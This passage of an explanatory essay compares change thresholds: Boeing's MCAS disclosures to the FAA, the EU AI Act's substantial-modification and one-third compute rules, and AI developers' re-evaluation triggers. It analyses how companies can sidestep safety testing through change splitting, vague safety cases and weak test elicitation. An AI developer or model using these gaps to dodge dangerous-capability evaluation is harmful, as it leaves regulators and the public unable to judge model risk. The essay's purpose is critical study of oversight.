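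MCAS originally operated only at high speed, in conditions passengers would rarely experience, and could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing had used software of the same name on a military tanker, but with more safeguards. The tanker's version used at least two sensors to measure the angle at which the wings met the air, acted only once per activation, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the controls. The MAX version used one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly.

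In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator. He found the situation "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a failure within four seconds. Boeing included the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no evidence that the company shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots.

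Boeing employees discussed what to call the software in May and June 2013. Their problem statement began, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because manuals and training would have to change. They considered dropping the name MCAS but decided to use it inside Boeing and describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabilizer. According to an email summarizing the meeting, emphasizing a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact".

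The description was technically correct, since MCAS was part of the speed trim system, but it left out what mattered most to a pilot. MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than Speed Trim did, and investigators of the first crash thought a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake one for the other. Boeing could reclassify MCAS without making a false statement by choosing which category an accurate description emphasized.

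The largest change came on 30 March 2016, when the program's managers approved a version of MCAS that also worked at low speeds. They did so because test pilots had found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at those speeds. Each activation could now move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before, and repeated activations could move it much farther unless the pilots corrected each one.

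Hours later, Forkner asked an FAA official to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. Boeing told the FAA that the software operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he sent the request.

After redesigning MCAS, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts of the system failed. One of its engineers had already asked in December 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble. After a test flight in June 2016, another asked what would happen if the sensor gave a wrong reading, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either crash. A third asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue and was told that it probably was not, except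 that a pilot might "fight the MCAS input" and end up with the stabilizer badly out of position.

Two months after that exchange, the FAA provisionally approved Level B training and later estimated that pilots could complete the computer course in about two hours. In January 2017, Boeing also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the tables listing the differences between the two models. The FAA certified the aircraft that March.

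### What Boeing disclosed

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. Its account and the investigators' findings overlap more than the dispute would suggest:

| Matter | Boeing's account | Investigators' findings |
|---|---|---|
| The existence of MCAS | Boeing named it to regulators and customers and called it new | The FAA knew of it, but separate groups received fragments of information |
| The 2016 redesign | Boeing told the FAA about the low-speed extension, and FAA staff saw it in test flights | Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe it |
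| The manuals | Pilots needed to know how to fly the aircraft, not the details of each system | Boeing wanted to avoid the costs of more certification work and training |
| The slow response in the simulator | No rule required Boeing to share it | At least four employees with FAA authority knew, and there is no evidence that any told the FAA |

Both accounts of the redesign can be true, because an FAA test pilot may have watched the new version work while the official responsible for the manual was still thinking of the old one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that if FAA technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, a document for resolving a difficult certification question. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 issue papers for the MAX, but none specifically about MCAS.

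The FAA's account changed over time. A draft internal review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no failure to comply with the rules. In May 2019 the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told Congress that MCAS seemed to him a safety-critical system, which would have meant more scrutiny. Yet later that year the FAA still said on its website that the MAX had "minor changes" from its predecessor, although it had found in 2012 that the changes were significant.

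### Boeing employees with FAA authority

The FAA lets certain Boeing employees approve designs on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept control of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated approval of one in December 2016 and the other a month later, shortly before certifying the aircraft.

In 2013, one of these employees agreed to the plan to describe MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim. Boeing had asked him to check whether the plan was acceptable, but the House committee found no evidence that he told the FAA about it. The committee acknowledged that not every such omission broke FAA rules.

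In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the employees with FAA authority who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) notes that the international panel also found "undue pressures" on these employees. Pressure explains only part of the failure, because the panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX and that those it assigned did not know enough about MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2019). Even an independent regulator is likely to depend on the manufacturer to point out which of 201 changes deserve attention if it has too few specialists.

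Boeing continued to defend the lower training level after the first crash. In January 2019 it proposed Level A for MCAS, which would have required pilots only to read about it. On 1 March the FAA warned that the revised software might not qualify for Level A. The second crash came nine days later. In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. By then it estimated the cost of the crisis at nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times the largest possible rebate to Southwest.

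### The criminal case

Prosecutors focused on the FAA group that had set the training level. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group about the extension of MCAS to low speeds. As a result, the group left MCAS out of its final report on pilot training. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to compensate airlines. Prosecutors based the criminal fine of $243.6 million on what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training.

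A fine equal to the gain is a weak deterrent when a company might escape detection. Compensation and the grounding made the total cost far higher, but only because the aircraft crashed. If MCAS had never malfunctioned, Boeing would probably have kept the savings.

Forkner was the only individual prosecutors charged. They alleged that he learned of the low-speed extension in November 2016 and did not tell the FAA, but a jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022. The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected the plea deal that December, and in 2025 the department reached a new agreement that spared Boeing a conviction. The Spanish blogger Wicho (2025) reported in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* that the judge dismissed the case that November at the department's request, although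 he disagreed with the decision. Some families have continued to seek damages in civil court. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes preparations for a third federal jury trial in Illinois over the second crash.

### The 2020 reform

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires airliner manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, including the ways it can fail. They must also report failures they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic. These requirements would have covered both MCAS and the 2012 simulator result.

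The manufacturer must also report any later change that would materially alter what it has told the FAA. The FAA has to check at several stages of certification whether changes have made a system novel or unusual. In such a check of MCAS after March 2016, the FAA would have compared the low-speed version with the one it had originally heard about.

The law also made delegation stricter. The FAA must approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and it can fine supervisors who interfere with their work. The FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. Congress told the FAA to re-examine the changed product rule with foreign regulators, but did not set a new threshold for when an old design needs a new certificate.

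Most of these reforms make concealment easier to detect and add some penalties for it, but they do not reduce the profit from staying below the simulator threshold. Airlines still have to spend time and money on simulator training, and they can still ask the manufacturer for a rebate if the FAA requires that training. Regulators could weaken this incentive by requiring a short simulator session for every new derivative, much as the SEC applied clawbacks to both kinds of restatement. Some pilots would train unnecessarily, but manufacturers would gain less from making an aircraft seem familiar.

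Commercial pressure soon tested one of the law's own thresholds, which barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after 27 December 2022. As the deadline approached, the MAX 7 and MAX 10 were still uncertified, and Boeing's chief executive said the company might cancel the MAX 10. Boeing argued that having the same alerts across the MAX family would be safer than making pilots switch between two systems. That argument is reasonable, but it would also justify keeping the old alerts on every future 737.

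Congress exempted both models that December. In return, it required an additional check on the angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings. Boeing would also have to add both safeguards to MAX aircraft already in service. Both were useful to passengers, but lawmakers had moved the deadline when they already knew which company's aircraft would miss it.

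## Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, a company that changes a system used for a sensitive purpose, such as hiring, must judge whether the change is a "substantial modification". If a company retrains another developer's general-purpose model, the kind behind ChatGPT, it can instead compare the computing power it used with a numerical threshold.

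The Act's strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring, education and policing, and AI safety components in products such as toys. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider, usually its developer, must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after the system goes on sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change.

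Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, which Recital 128 describes as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions. Changes to such a system or its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider had already determined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

The exception resembles the FDA's change plans for medical devices, but the provider of a hiring tool carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve its list of future changes before the tool goes on sale. Among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor.

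### Three updates to a hiring tool

Suppose a vendor sells a retailer a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, such a tool is high-risk if its scores are the main basis for filtering candidates (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). The tool adjusts its scoring every month by learning from recruiters' decisions.

In the first assessment, the vendor set two limits for this learning. On a fixed set of test applications, the tool must agree with experienced recruiters at least 80 percent of the time, and it must shortlist women at no less than 90 percent of the rate for men.

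| Update | Result | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The tool learns from six months of recruiters' decisions | 84% agreement; it shortlists 30% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 93% | Not a substantial modification |
| The vendor replaces the language model inside the tool, which the first assessment did not plan for | Agreement rises to 91%, but the ratio falls to 85% | Very probably a substantial modification, because it affects compliance |
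| The retailer also uses the tool to choose employees for promotion, and adds attendance and performance data | The tool has a new purpose and uses data on which nobody validated it | Substantial modification |

If the first update had lowered the share of women shortlisted to 26 percent, the ratio would have been 87 percent, outside the vendor's limit, and the exception would not have covered the change. The vendor could have avoided reassessment after the second update by planning for a new language model and testing for its effects in the first assessment, because Article 3(23) excludes planned changes even when the system does not learn on its own.

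The third update makes the retailer the provider of the modified tool, so the retailer must arrange the new assessment. The vendor must supply information and reasonable technical help. However, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds no direct duty on the retailer to tell the vendor about the modification, so the vendor may not know its help is needed.

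The CERRE report on which this example is based also describes changes that are harder to classify. The retailer might start using the tool for all its vacancies, including senior ones, or lower the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. Lowering the score requires only the vendor's settings menu, but it could still make the tool riskier. A vendor might also try an update on a random group of customers and call it a test. The Act exempts testing before release but not testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear which category such a trial falls into.

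### The provider chooses the baseline

Because the definition excludes planned changes, a provider can reduce its later obligations by planning for many changes at the start. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice. A vendor may have to reassess its hiring tool often if its plan lets the tool learn only within narrow limits, but may never have to if the plan allows the tool's agreement with recruiters to fall to 60 percent.

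The tool must meet the Act's requirements throughout the range the vendor has described, which limits what the vendor can write. National authorities can also inspect the documentation and impose fines, but they do so once the vendor already has customers. An FDA reviewer can reject a vague plan before the first sale.

Small changes can also add up. CERRE suggests that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises much of the Act, consider checking periodically whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. It says the Office should weigh this against the extra work for companies, and it warns against reading the definition so broadly that providers stop improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are CERRE members and supported or contributed to the series that included the report. The warning is still reasonable, especially for updates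 that correct bias. CERRE also notes that the EU's handbook on product rules lets a provider reuse tests on anything the modification did not affect, which should make reassessment cheaper.

Periodic checks of one system would still miss some problems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to watch for deterioration afterwards. The second system raises the alarm earlier for patients with high scores. The first vendor recalibrates its scores under a plan it declared in advance, which makes them more accurate for elderly patients. But the other vendor validated the monitoring system on the old scores, so it may now raise the alarm too late. Together the two systems may have become more dangerous, even though neither has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

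In June 2026, CERRE was still waiting for the AI Office's guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE recommended lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, like those the EU already has for medical software.

### Why old systems may stay unchanged

Article 111 exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules take effect. Their providers have to comply only if they significantly change the design after that date. A provider with an exempt system therefore has a reason to avoid large improvements, or to describe them as small.

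The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules and with them the last day for entering this exempt group:

| | Sensitive uses, such as hiring | Safety components of regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Original start of the high-risk rules | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| New start | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Original cut-off for the exemption | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
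| New cut-off | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Extra time to qualify | 16 months | 24 months |

For products, the exemption's cut-off date was postponed by longer than the rules were. The original Article 111 set one cut-off for all high-risk systems, a year before the product rules were due to start. The new version ties each cut-off to the start of the corresponding rules.

According to the recitals of the Omnibus, if one unit of a "type and model" is lawfully on the market before the cut-off, the provider may keep selling units without additional certification as long as the design stays the same. A vendor that sells the first copy of a hiring tool on 1 December 2027 could therefore sell thousands more in 2028 and 2029 without a conformity assessment, while a competitor that launches an identical tool one day later would have to meet every requirement.

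The Omnibus gives no estimate of how many systems this will exempt. If companies launch 50 new kinds of hiring tool a month in the EU, the additional 16 months would add 800 to the exempt group. If a quarter of those still exempt undergo a significant redesign each year, 450 would remain exempt after two years. The real numbers may be hard to find, because providers do not have to enter exempt systems in the EU's register of high-risk systems. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change, but tools that only private employers use have no such deadline.

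*Digital omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Cobalt, points out that the Omnibus does not explain which design changes are significant. A recital in the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This is of limited help because the definition of a substantial modification refers to what was planned in the first conformity assessment, and an exempt system has never had one. If asked whether a change was foreseen, a provider could almost always point to internal plans that no regulator has seen.

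Some exempt systems will also be worse than they need to be. Suppose the vendor of an exempt hiring tool discovers that the tool underrates applicants who have taken parental leave, and that the best fix is a new model. Replacing the model might end the exemption and make the vendor meet all the high-risk requirements, so the vendor may prefer a smaller fix that works less well. Boeing had a similar reason to reject an additional airspeed indicator that might have led to simulator training. Customers could counter this incentive by refusing to buy tools that have not passed an assessment. Software is also redesigned often enough that many exemptions may not last long.

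The European Union said it postponed the rules because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected. This is a good reason for a delay, but instead of exempting every system launched in the meantime, lawmakers could have given those systems a final compliance date, as they did for public authorities. Parliament and the Council signed the Omnibus on 8 July 2026, 25 days before the rules for hiring tools would have applied.

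### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model usually has no single intended purpose to judge a change against. The Commission therefore uses a numeric rule based on training compute, the number of floating point operations (FLOP) used in training. As a first indication, it considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and the model can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm. Its provider must then notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks.

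Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which the Commission expects only in exceptional cases. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it must document its changes and the new training data but not the whole model.

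If the original model was trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A law firm that fine-tunes the model on its contracts with 3 × 10²¹ FLOP has used 0.05 percent of the original compute and does not become a provider. A company that continues the training on a large collection of scientific papers with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP has used 42 percent and becomes a provider.

A draft of the guidelines set a stricter, fixed threshold of roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for modifying any general-purpose model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*. The final threshold for the model in this example is more than 600 times as high. The Commission changed the threshold after a public consultation and before the obligations applied.

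Successive modifications are harder to count. Suppose a company modifies the same model in spring with 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and again in autumn with 1.2 × 10²⁴:

| Method of counting | Share of compute | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|
| Each modification against the original model | 25%, then 20% | No |
| Both modifications together against the original | 45% | Yes |
| The autumn modification against the spring version, which took 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total | 16% | No |

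The Commission's FAQ does not specify which method applies. Only the second method prevents change splitting. It would be easy to apply when one company makes both modifications, but if a second company buys the spring version and makes the autumn modification, neither company has used a third of the original compute. However, the Commission reserves the right to assess individual cases, and the one-third figure is an indication, not a safe harbor.

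Developers often keep their training compute secret. If the modifier can't reasonably be expected to know or estimate the figure, it uses a fallback threshold, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The fallback is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

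The fallback will usually be stricter than the real threshold. If a company modifies the model in the example with 5 × 10²² FLOP and doesn't know how much compute the original model used, it exceeds the fallback and becomes a provider, even though it used less than 1 percent of that amount. The stricter fallback gives modifiers a good reason to ask the developer for the figure and stops them from benefiting from not knowing it, whereas a drug company could avoid statistically significant evidence by not running a trial.

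The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer. Under the guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training on vast amounts of data. Any later work the developer does on it counts as part of the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the threshold for creating a new model applies only to other companies. OpenAI could therefore use far more than a third of the original compute to improve one of its own models without the result counting as a new model.

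This is less lenient than it sounds, because the developer's duties continue throughout the model's life. The developer must keep the model's documentation current and, for a model with systemic risk, continuously assess the dangers. The broad definition may still delay compliance for older models. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act, and an improved version of such a model would apparently keep that deadline unless the developer had done a new pre-training run.

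### When a developer must update its safety report

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds a more specific trigger for developers of models with systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter sends the AI Office a Model Report for each of these models, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, it must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined".

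The Code gives examples of such grounds. The model's capabilities may have changed materially through further training, new tools or more computing power when it answers. People may be using it in materially different ways, or it or a similar model may have been involved in a serious incident. New research may have shown that the original tests were unreliable. If the company itself changes the model, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

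This covers changes that the one-third rule would miss, such as letting ChatGPT Work act on websites that require a login. Under the Code, the developer would have to check whether its earlier case for safety assumed that the model could not use people's accounts. If it did, the developer would need to update the report before the launch.

The weakness is that developers decide whether a change has materially undermined their own argument, and a vague argument is harder to undermine than a precise one. A developer that reported its model "does not meaningfully help" someone planning a cyberattack can defend that conclusion after many improvements to the model. But if it reported that the model failed all 20 tasks in a particular test, a new version that completes six of them plainly needs to be reassessed.

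To limit this problem, Measure 7.2 requires the developer to state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, that is grounds for an update. The developer thus commits itself in its own words, and the AI Office can read the commitment before any dispute arises. The Office could accomplish a lot by objecting to conditions that no test result could meet.

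The Code also requires a developer to send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. A developer may skip an update if the model has not changed in the relevant respects, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies under the Code as similarly safe or safer than one already assessed. This rule should catch many small updates that no one considered material on their own. Some developers' own safety policies instead call for new tests when computing power has grown by a given multiple.

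### Whether compute measures the right thing

Training compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's abilities. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, made by training its existing V3 base model to reason through problems. By DeepSeek's figures, this took about 101,000 hours on its H800 chips, less than 4 percent of the 2.8 million hours used for V3. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition for school students rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. Chip hours do not correspond exactly to FLOP, but the gap is so wide that another company could almost certainly have made the same improvement while staying well below the one-third threshold.

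Training methods have become more efficient, and some changes need no training at all. According to CERRE's 2026 report, a model can gain new capabilities from new external tools, revised instructions or software that lets it work as an agent. A company can also make a model more dangerous by weakening the filters that block harmful requests. Conversely, a company might use 40 percent of the original compute to teach a model several more languages and cross the threshold without adding much risk.

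One advantage of compute is that people can check it. A company plans its large training runs in advance and pays for the chips, so it can estimate the figure before training, and an inspector can compare it with invoices and usage records. The figure also doesn't depend on the choice of test. A bank, by contrast, uses the model under review to calculate the reduction in its risk-weighted assets. False alarms create a fairly small burden as long as the new provider only has to document its modification, but the burden is greater for a model with systemic risk.

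As an alternative, the Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes measuring how much a modified model's behavior differs from the original's, either directly or through proxies related to the modification process. Direct measurement could compare the two models' scores across a range of abilities, or their answers to the same questions. Direct measurement would have caught R1-Zero. But a model can change many of its answers without becoming more dangerous, and the modifier would have an interest in choosing questions on which the two versions agree. Someone else would have to choose the questions, and probably keep them secret.

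The EU's bank rules combine percentages with a list of changes that need approval regardless of their measured effect. A similar list for AI models could include giving a model control of users' accounts or removing safeguards against weapons advice. The one-third rule would still help catch large training efforts, and companies would have less freedom to make dangerous changes that need little compute. However, the list would need regular revision, and companies would argue about its wording.

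For now, the rule's effect below the one-third compute threshold depends on how the AI Office interprets a "significant change" in capabilities. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that a newer FAQ from the AI Office relates a modifier's obligations to the level of modification and to who controls the resulting system. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but according to CADE, the Office expects to keep relying mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those fail. A company that makes a powerful change with little compute may therefore settle its status in private discussions with the Office after it has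 built the product.

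## When AI developers test a changed model again

Before releasing a powerful new model, a developer usually tests whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The model's abilities may grow after these tests, so developers need a re-evaluation trigger, an amount of change after which they must repeat them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all began with numeric triggers and later replaced the numbers with verbal descriptions.

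A developer can improve a model after release by training it further. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1-Zero this way, with less than 4 percent of the chip hours it had used to train V3. A developer can also give the model tools, such as a search engine, or software that lets it plan and carry out a long task.

Finally, it can spend more computing time on each answer, so that the model reasons for longer or makes several attempts. Suppose a model solves a hard task in 10 percent of attempts. Ten independent attempts will include at least one correct solution 65 percent of the time, and 30 attempts will do so 96 percent of the time. If someone can recognize a correct solution, a test that allowed one attempt would badly understate what a user can do with the model, even though nobody has retrained it.

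### Tests at every fourfold increase

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training. It also promised to test them every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and tools.

Effective compute is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to match its new model using its old methods. If a developer trains a model with twice the computing power used for the last one, and better methods make each operation twice as productive, effective compute rises fourfold. The EU's one-third rule is based only on raw computing power, so it excludes gains from better methods.

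Nobody can read the productivity of a method off an invoice, so a developer has to infer it from the model's performance. Anthropic suggested using the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Researchers often describe the relation between loss L and training compute C as

L = E + A × C^(−α),

where E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and α are constants estimated from earlier models. If the old model has loss L₀ and the new one L₁, effective compute has grown by a factor of

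K = [(L₀ − E) / (L₁ − E)]^(1/α).

If E is 1.70, α is 0.15, and the loss falls from 2.10 to 2.025, then K is 4.0 and the developer must run its tests. But K depends heavily on α, which the developer must use judgment to estimate. An engineer who estimated α at 0.17 would get a K of 3.4 and conclude that no tests were due, while an estimate of 0.13 would give 4.9.

Anthropic combined the trigger with a safety buffer. It aimed to design tests that would raise an alarm while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of the alarm in one round of tests, and its effective compute would grow fourfold before the next. The alarm would then go off with a 1.5-fold increase left before the dangerous level.

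Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, set a sixfold interval and a buffer of at least the same size. A model that narrowly avoided the alarm could therefore reach the dangerous level just as the next tests were due. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase in compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits a common rule of thumb that developers should increase training data in proportion to model size. Compute then grows with the square of model size, and the square root of six is about 2.4.

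OpenAI chose the shortest interval. Its December 2023 framework, quoted in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, called for tests at every twofold increase during training.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Anthropic, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in effective compute | 2× | 4× | 6× |
| Tests during a hundredfold increase | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Interval for later improvements | — | 3 months | 3 months of fine-tuning |

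These promises also differed in strength. Anthropic committed to its intervals, whereas Google DeepMind was only "aiming" to keep to its own, as the post *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* pointed out.

### Three days late

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and published four ways in which it had fallen short. Anthropic (2026) still lists them on its page of policy updates:

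- It finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month interval had ended.
- It replaced the sample tasks in its test of autonomous work without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.
- In one area, it had not designed the tests to provide the sixfold buffer.

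Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It said the three extra days had let its staff get better performance out of the model, which improved the tests. It then extended the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

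The delay was probably the least important of the four. Omitting step-by-step reasoning from a test may make a harmful model appear harmless, and a three-day delay would rarely matter as much. But delays are easier to detect, because anyone can check the dates, while only an expert with access to the test can find a weak technique. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both the delay and the weakness in its technique.

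Anthropic also doubled its own testing interval just after missing the old deadline, though its explanation is still plausible. The revised policy said that testing and the decision based on it should ideally take about a month. At that pace, testers would be busy for four months a year on a three-month schedule and two months on a six-month schedule. However, if the only problem had been a three-day delay, Anthropic could have allowed a short grace period.

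It also dropped the sixfold buffer, because the science of testing was not good enough to predict confidently how far a model was from danger. It required informal forecasts instead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger and improved its wording. A model needed comprehensive tests if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had them, which Anthropic defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. The employee responsible for the policy could also order tests at any time.

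Comparing each model with the last one tested prevents a developer from avoiding a new test by splitting a large change into small ones. The employee could use discretion only to add tests, so Anthropic had the flexibility to use judgment while keeping the numeric minimum.

In footnotes, Anthropic said that how to measure effective compute was an open research question and warned that it might switch to another metric. It counted later improvements in calendar months because it had no way to measure their effect.

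### "Significantly more capable"

Anthropic removed the fourfold trigger when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The new version required a new discussion of risk when the company released a model it judged "significantly more capable" than those covered in its latest Risk Report. A Risk Report is a public assessment of the dangers of Anthropic's models, including the results of capability tests.

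The July 2026 version keeps the phrase, but Anthropic now compares the new model with all models whose relevant risks it has analyzed in public, whether in a Risk Report, a system card or elsewhere. A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic could therefore make a series of small improvements without meeting the trigger if it published a brief analysis of each, because each analysis would raise the baseline for the next. That is less harmful than ordinary change splitting, since the public would at least see the analyses.

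The policy does not define "significantly", and Anthropic decides whether a model qualifies. The company must still publish a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. If it decides that a new model is not significantly more capable, the analysis can wait for the next report. Each report covers models released up to a cutoff date at most 30 days before publication, so the analysis of a model released just after the cutoff could be published about seven months later.

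Anthropic also commissions a review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. An outside reviewer could easily show that a report was late, but would find it much harder to show that Anthropic was wrong to call a model only slightly more capable, especially because the review covers procedure and not the substance of Anthropic's decisions.

Google DeepMind's wording has also become harder to apply. In September 2025, its *Frontier Safety Framework* called for another risk assessment if a later version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, adds the condition that the improvement could "materially undermine" the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. This phrase closely resembles the EU Code of Practice's trigger for updating safety reports.

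Under the 2025 wording, a much better model needed a new assessment even if it had improved only at translation. The second condition avoids such assessments, but it also gives the company another way to conclude that no assessment is due. Google DeepMind now also describes how it checks for change. After further training, it compares the new version's size, general test scores and other characteristics with those of the last fully assessed version. It may also run short versions of its dangerous-capability tests. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new framework an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

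OpenAI moved away from its twofold rule in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated product that could plausibly reach a capability threshold existing safeguards do not address. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published for California and EU law, does depend on legal compute thresholds.

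| | What triggers new work | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A public model is significantly more capable than all those already analyzed in public | Publish an analysis of its risks |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | A later version is materially better, and this could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable | Repeat the full capability assessment |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A product could plausibly reach a capability threshold without adequate safeguards in place | Test it under the framework |

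OpenAI's trigger is the most closely tied to danger, and it covers new features as well as new training. It is also somewhat circular, because the company must estimate whether a product might be dangerous to decide whether it must test for danger. Google DeepMind's quick checks at least give its staff some fresh evidence for that decision.

### "Not a frontier model" and "experimental"

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need one because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

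Whether that was reasonable depends on which earlier model GPT-4.1 is compared with. It was a large improvement on GPT-4o, which it was meant to replace for many tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 scored 55 percent on a test of fixing real software bugs, up from 33 percent for GPT-4o. But OpenAI also had reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and had already published system cards for several of them. If one of those models had equal or greater dangerous abilities, GPT-4.1 added little risk. Anthropic's current policy would allow a similar argument, because it compares a new model with all those already analyzed.

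The argument needs evidence, however, because a model can be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task, or cheap enough for criminals to use on a much larger scale. Without a system card, outsiders had to take the classification on trust. A one-page comparison with the strongest model already tested would have let them check the claim.

OpenAI published its revised framework the day after it released GPT-4.1. The framework covers incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. OpenAI presumably chose "unexpectedly" because it would already have planned tests for improvements it foresaw. Read literally, though, the word could exclude a large improvement that OpenAI had intended.

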